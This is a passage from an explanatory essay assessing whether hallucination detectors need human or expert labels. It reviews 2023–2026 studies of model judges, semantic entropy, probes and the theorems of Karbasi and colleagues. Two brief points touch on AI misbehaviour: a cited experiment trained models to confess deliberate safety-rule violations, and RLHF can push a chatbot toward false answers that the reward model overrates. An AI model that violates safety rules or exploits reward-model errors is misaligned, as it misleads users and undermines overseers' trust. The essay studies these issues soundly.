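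### Labels from programs, documents and other models

The possibility theorem requires correct labels, but people do not have to produce them. In mathematics and programming, software can often do it. A proof checker verifies each step of a proof, and a test runs a program and compares the result with the expected one. Karbasi and colleagues cite two sources for RLHF's use of negative examples: DeepMind's announcement of AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems, and a paper on formal mathematical reasoning. Both concern formal mathematics, where proof checkers supply much of the feedback.

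If a checker rejects a proof, the proof is invalid, but its conclusion may still be true. A program that passes every test may still contain a fault. But tests can be enough, because the detector in the possibility theorem uses only the labels on false statements. Each faulty program that the model can produce must fail at least one test, but nobody has to prove that the other programs are correct.

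Developers can ask a language model to check answers about ordinary facts against documents. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) used GLM-5.1 as such a judge in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*. One question asked who had won Director of the Year at a film festival, and the reference text identified the winner only as the director of *Barbie*. The tested model correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", but the judge labelled the answer a hallucination. A single wrong label like this would make the theorem's detector report a hallucination forever.

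The judge agreed with a human annotator on 173 of 200 answers, or 86.5%. The judge and a cruder automatic rule had disagreed on half of the 200, so the figure does not estimate the judge's usual accuracy.

Most automatic labels still depend on tests, specifications and reference documents that people write. Defenders of human feedback can point to this, but it supports using human knowledge somewhere in the process, which is a much broader recommendation than RLHF.

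### The limits of expert judgement

Karbasi and colleagues write of expert-labelled examples, but experts also make mistakes. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, studied chatbot responses about mental health. For each label, three people from different groups, such as clinicians, patients and carers, had to agree, and a senior expert resolved disagreements. The researchers then measured how well individuals matched these labels, using

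F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged responses that are hallucinations and recall is the share of hallucinations that the person flags.

Nine licensed mental health providers averaged 0.43, seventeen patients 0.62 and fifteen members of the public 0.67. These groups are small, and the researchers had kept only the 55 of 233 participants who scored at least 0.2. Even so, nothing in the results suggests that professional training made people's labels more reliable. Careful procedures can reduce mistakes, as the three-person rule was meant to do, but they also make each label more expensive.

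The theorem assumes that someone eventually labels every output of the model, but even experts cannot judge everything. The assumption also conflicts with the usual purpose of a detector, which is to judge statements that nobody has checked.

### Training a generator

RLHF trains the chatbot itself, whereas the detection theorems concern a separate program that judges a fixed model. Karbasi and colleagues could reply that the reward model is a kind of detector, since it scores answers. They also cite results showing that generators trained with labels can cover all of K without making false statements. These results support their conclusion better than the detection theorems do, but they still require labels that correctly identify what is true, rather than what people prefer.

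RLHF also changes the model under test, whereas in the detection game the adversary fixes the output set before the first label arrives. The chatbot's outputs change in response to the reward model's scores, so if the reward model overrates certain false answers, training makes the chatbot produce more of them.

Feedback may also fail because the model has no internal sign that an answer is wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to confess their misbehaviour. The models learned to confess deliberate violations of safety rules but not hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that training cannot make a model report errors it cannot distinguish from correct answers.

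### Models as judges since 2023

Karbasi and colleagues support their argument with experiments from 2023 and 2024. One source, *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, introduced ReaLMistake, a set of errors that language models made on tasks where people can agree whether an answer is wrong. According to Karbasi and colleagues, models performed poorly at judging other models' answers.

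How well models can currently judge answers depends heavily on what they can consult. Janiak and colleagues asked three people to label 200 answers and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that judged whether each answer matched the correct one. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.72 for agreement with the people, while ROUGE, which measures word overlap, scored 0.14. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, testing six groups of hallucination measures on the outputs of 37 models. The results of many measures often differed from human judgments, and evaluation by GPT-4 worked best overall. But when Hussain and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to judge mental health responses, it found only 9% of the hallucinations.

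In another of the cited experiments, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle (*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*). The task was to find the first mistake in each solution or report that there was none. GPT-4, the best of five models, was right in 52.9% of cases. Human annotators without special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly on four of the five kinds of puzzle.

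Tyen and colleagues found that a model became better at correcting a mistake when they told it where the mistake was. The model did not have to detect the mistake, so this result does not show what Karbasi and colleagues say the study shows, that a little human feedback greatly improves detection. Another result from the study fits that claim better. A small classifier trained on labelled mistakes from other kinds of puzzle found mistakes better than a large model that was only prompted.

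Three years later, in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave the same puzzles to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The table compares the accuracy of one of them, OpenAI's o3, with GPT-4's.

| Puzzle | GPT-4, judging the whole solution at once | GPT-4, best of three prompting methods | o3 |
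|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 17.1% | 44.3% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |

Von Recum and colleagues compare o3 with GPT-4's results from judging whole solutions, which exaggerates the improvement on some puzzles. GPT-4 had almost matched o3 at tracking objects when given a better prompt. The overall improvement is still large, and the claim that models cannot find reasoning errors is out of date.

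In another experiment, von Recum and colleagues inserted a false mathematical statement into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The nine models they tested usually recovered and reached the right answer, although nobody had labelled the statement as false. The researchers had chosen problems that all the models could already solve.

These results have little to do with the obstacle in the impossibility theorem, because the rules of each puzzle leave only one candidate language and so there is nothing to learn about K. GPT-4 failed to work out answers from information it already had. o3's success isn't evidence against labels either, because reasoning models usually learn from programs that label their final answers right or wrong.

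A model that is better at finding errors does not necessarily make fewer errors. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning increased hallucinations or made models less likely to decline a question. They suggest the training rewards models for attempting an answer.

### Detectors that use no labels

Some detectors look for signs that a model is uncertain and need no examples labelled true or false. The best known, semantic entropy, dates in its current form from a 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues. The detector samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

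H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. If all ten answers are "Canberra", H is 0. If six are "Canberra" and four are "Sydney", H is about 0.67, which suggests that the model is guessing. But if all ten are "Sydney", H is 0 again, so the method cannot catch an error that the model makes consistently.

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. According to Yona and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task in the 2024 paper.

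Later tests of semantic entropy gave mixed results. Janiak and colleagues tested it on three sets of questions, using first ROUGE and then a model judge to decide which answers were correct. Switching to the judge raised its average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.76 for a Llama model but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.71 for a Mistral model. Fonseca and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method on newer models and obtained AUROCs of 0.77 for OLMoE and 0.58 for Gemma 4.

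Other label-free methods depended much more on ROUGE. The largest fall that Janiak and colleagues report is for perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model found its own answer. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on one set of questions. They report this as a fall of 45.9% because they divide by the lower score, but it is 31% of the original score. They also found that answer length often detected hallucinations as well as the more elaborate methods did.

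Yona and colleagues calculated how many correct answers a model would lose if it used detectors with such scores to withhold doubtful answers. They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time. With a detector whose AUROC is 0.71, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28%. The share of correct answers withheld falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which they say no current method reaches on questions that demand factual knowledge.

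Some detectors described as label-free still need labels for tuning. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested one such detector, ReDeEP, on the Dolly dataset. Its AUROC was 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly, but only 0.50 with settings chosen on another dataset.

### Detectors trained on labels

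Karbasi and colleagues also emphasise an experiment with SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. SAPLMA is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and it was trained on sentences labelled true or false. Karbasi and colleagues cite its advantage over methods based on the model's probabilities as evidence that labels help detection.

Later researchers tested SAPLMA on RAGTruth, a collection of responses that models wrote from a supplied source, in which annotators marked every passage the source did not support. The paper that introduced ReDeEP reported an AUROC of 0.70 for SAPLMA. Dubanowska and colleagues scored 0.71 by flagging every response to a data-to-text task, without using the response's content. This worked because the tested model hallucinated in 86% of those tasks and in about half of the others. In their own test, SAPLMA scored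 0.75 overall but only 0.55 to 0.60 within each kind of task, where flagging by task type cannot help.

The detectors also failed on new material. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. All five scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The researchers also cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance just by negating the test sentences.

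More recent probes have done better. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski trained a probe on 15,090 RAGTruth responses with human labels. The probe reads a second model, the observer, rather than the model that wrote the response, while the observer processes the source, the question and the response. They also asked each observer whether the response contained anything unsupported, which allows a comparison with and without the additional labels.

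Fonseca and colleagues instead trained their detector on labels from the model judge. The detector uses signals from models made up of many small "expert" networks, including how much those networks disagree. The training questions came from 2024 and 2025 news quizzes, and the test questions came from later quizzes and four other datasets.

Hussain and colleagues combined human labels with judgements by models. In one experiment, three language models scored each mental health response on criteria such as contradictions and relevance. The researchers then either took a majority vote or trained a classifier on the scores and human labels.

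| Material | Without training on these labels | With training on these labels | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, four observers | 0.42–0.73 (asking the observer) | 0.88–0.89 (probe on the same observer) | AUROC |
| Answers by Gemma 4 | 0.48–0.72 (eight methods) | 0.91 | AUROC |
| Answers by OLMoE | 0.17–0.87 (eight methods) | 0.88 | AUROC |
| Mental health responses | 0.37 (majority vote) | 0.73 (classifier on the models' scores) | F1 |

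The detector trained on labels beat the best label-free method in every row, though only slightly for OLMoE. Perplexity, the worst method for OLMoE, scored 0.17, which means it ranked the answers almost backwards. Reversing its scores would give 0.83, but a developer would need some labels to know to reverse them.

### How far to trust the scores

Rathmayr and colleagues point out that mixing tasks with different hallucination rates makes ranking easier, which raises the scores. When they averaged their best probe's AUROC over separate tasks, it fell from 0.89 to 0.86. They also used only one untuned question when they asked the observers directly, so a better question might narrow the gap. Response length explains little of the probe's success, since its AUROC was still 0.88 among responses of similar length.

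The Gemma 4 result may have a similar weakness. Fonseca and colleagues had the model answer each question once with a reference text and once without. In their training data, the judge labelled 85% of the answers without a reference text as hallucinations, but 13% of the answers with one. On those data, a rule that flagged every answer written without a reference text would have an AUROC of 0.86. The test sets mix the same two kinds of answer, so the detector may partly be recognising whether the model had a reference text. The same judge labelled the test answers, so the detector may have learned some of the judge's mistakes and been scored as correct for repeating them.

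In the mental health study, only 87 of 4,418 responses contained hallucinations, so the researchers balanced the data to have equal numbers of good and bad responses. Flagging every response in the balanced data gives an F1 of 0.67. Their main classifier, which uses features such as whether a named drug seems to be invented, scored 0.72. Its accuracy of 75% is a clearer sign of progress, because GPT-4o-mini as a judge was 55% accurate. But a classifier trained on simple text statistics, such as length and the number of hedging words, reached 67% accuracy without any language model.

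Testing on balanced data also understates the share of warnings that are false. The reported precision and recall imply that the main classifier flags about 67% of hallucinations and 20% of good responses. If only 2% of responses contained hallucinations, as in the full dataset, about 94% of its warnings would be false.

Results on new datasets have improved since 2025 but remain uneven. When Rathmayr and colleagues tested their RAGTruth probes on HaluEval, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.94 for question answering but between 0.64 and 0.70 for summaries. Fonseca and colleagues' detector ranked answers well on all four new datasets. For Gemma 4, however, the cut-off they had chosen for raising an alarm no longer worked, and the detector's F1 fell from 0.80 on news quizzes to between 0.41 and 0.64 elsewhere.

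These studies do not settle whether human labels are better than automatic ones. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on up to 428,619 answers labelled by word overlap with a correct answer, and the AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.72. But those probes also lacked source text and differed in other ways. Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest that labels from a good model judge can be enough to train a useful detector.

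### How the experiments bear on the theorems

Experiments can show whether the theorems' assumptions describe real detectors, though they cannot refute the proofs. Labels made detection easier in the comparisons with and without them, which agrees with the theorems. This is weak support, because almost any account of machine learning predicts that a classifier improves with labelled examples. The trained detectors' failures on new datasets do not count against the possibility theorem, because the theorem does not cover judgements of unlabelled answers.

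The RAGTruth results are even less relevant to the missing information in the impossibility theorem, which is about which possible world is the real one. RAGTruth counts a response as a hallucination if its source does not support it. The detector can read that source, so it only needs to work out what the text implies.

Label-free detectors with an AUROC of 0.79 do not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem requires a final, correct verdict on everything a model can produce, in every possible world. A detector can fail that standard and still rank most of a few thousand test answers correctly.

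Semantic entropy also relies on models answering more consistently when they are right, a correlation that the theorem neither assumes nor rules out. The correlation is useful, but it fails when a model repeats a common misconception every time it is asked.

The claim that detectors need expert feedback to succeed is less well supported than the theorem, whether success means meeting the theorem's standard or giving useful warnings. Neither trained nor label-free detectors have met that standard, and label-free detectors sometimes give useful warnings. However, the language models in these tests had usually received some human feedback during their own training, so the tests do not show what would happen without any human feedback.

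A more direct test would be to train two detectors on equal numbers of examples, one on true statements only and the other on a mixture of true and false ones. If the theorems explain why detection is hard in practice, the detector trained on the mixture should do much better, especially on statements that differ from a true one in a single detail. None of these studies made that comparison.
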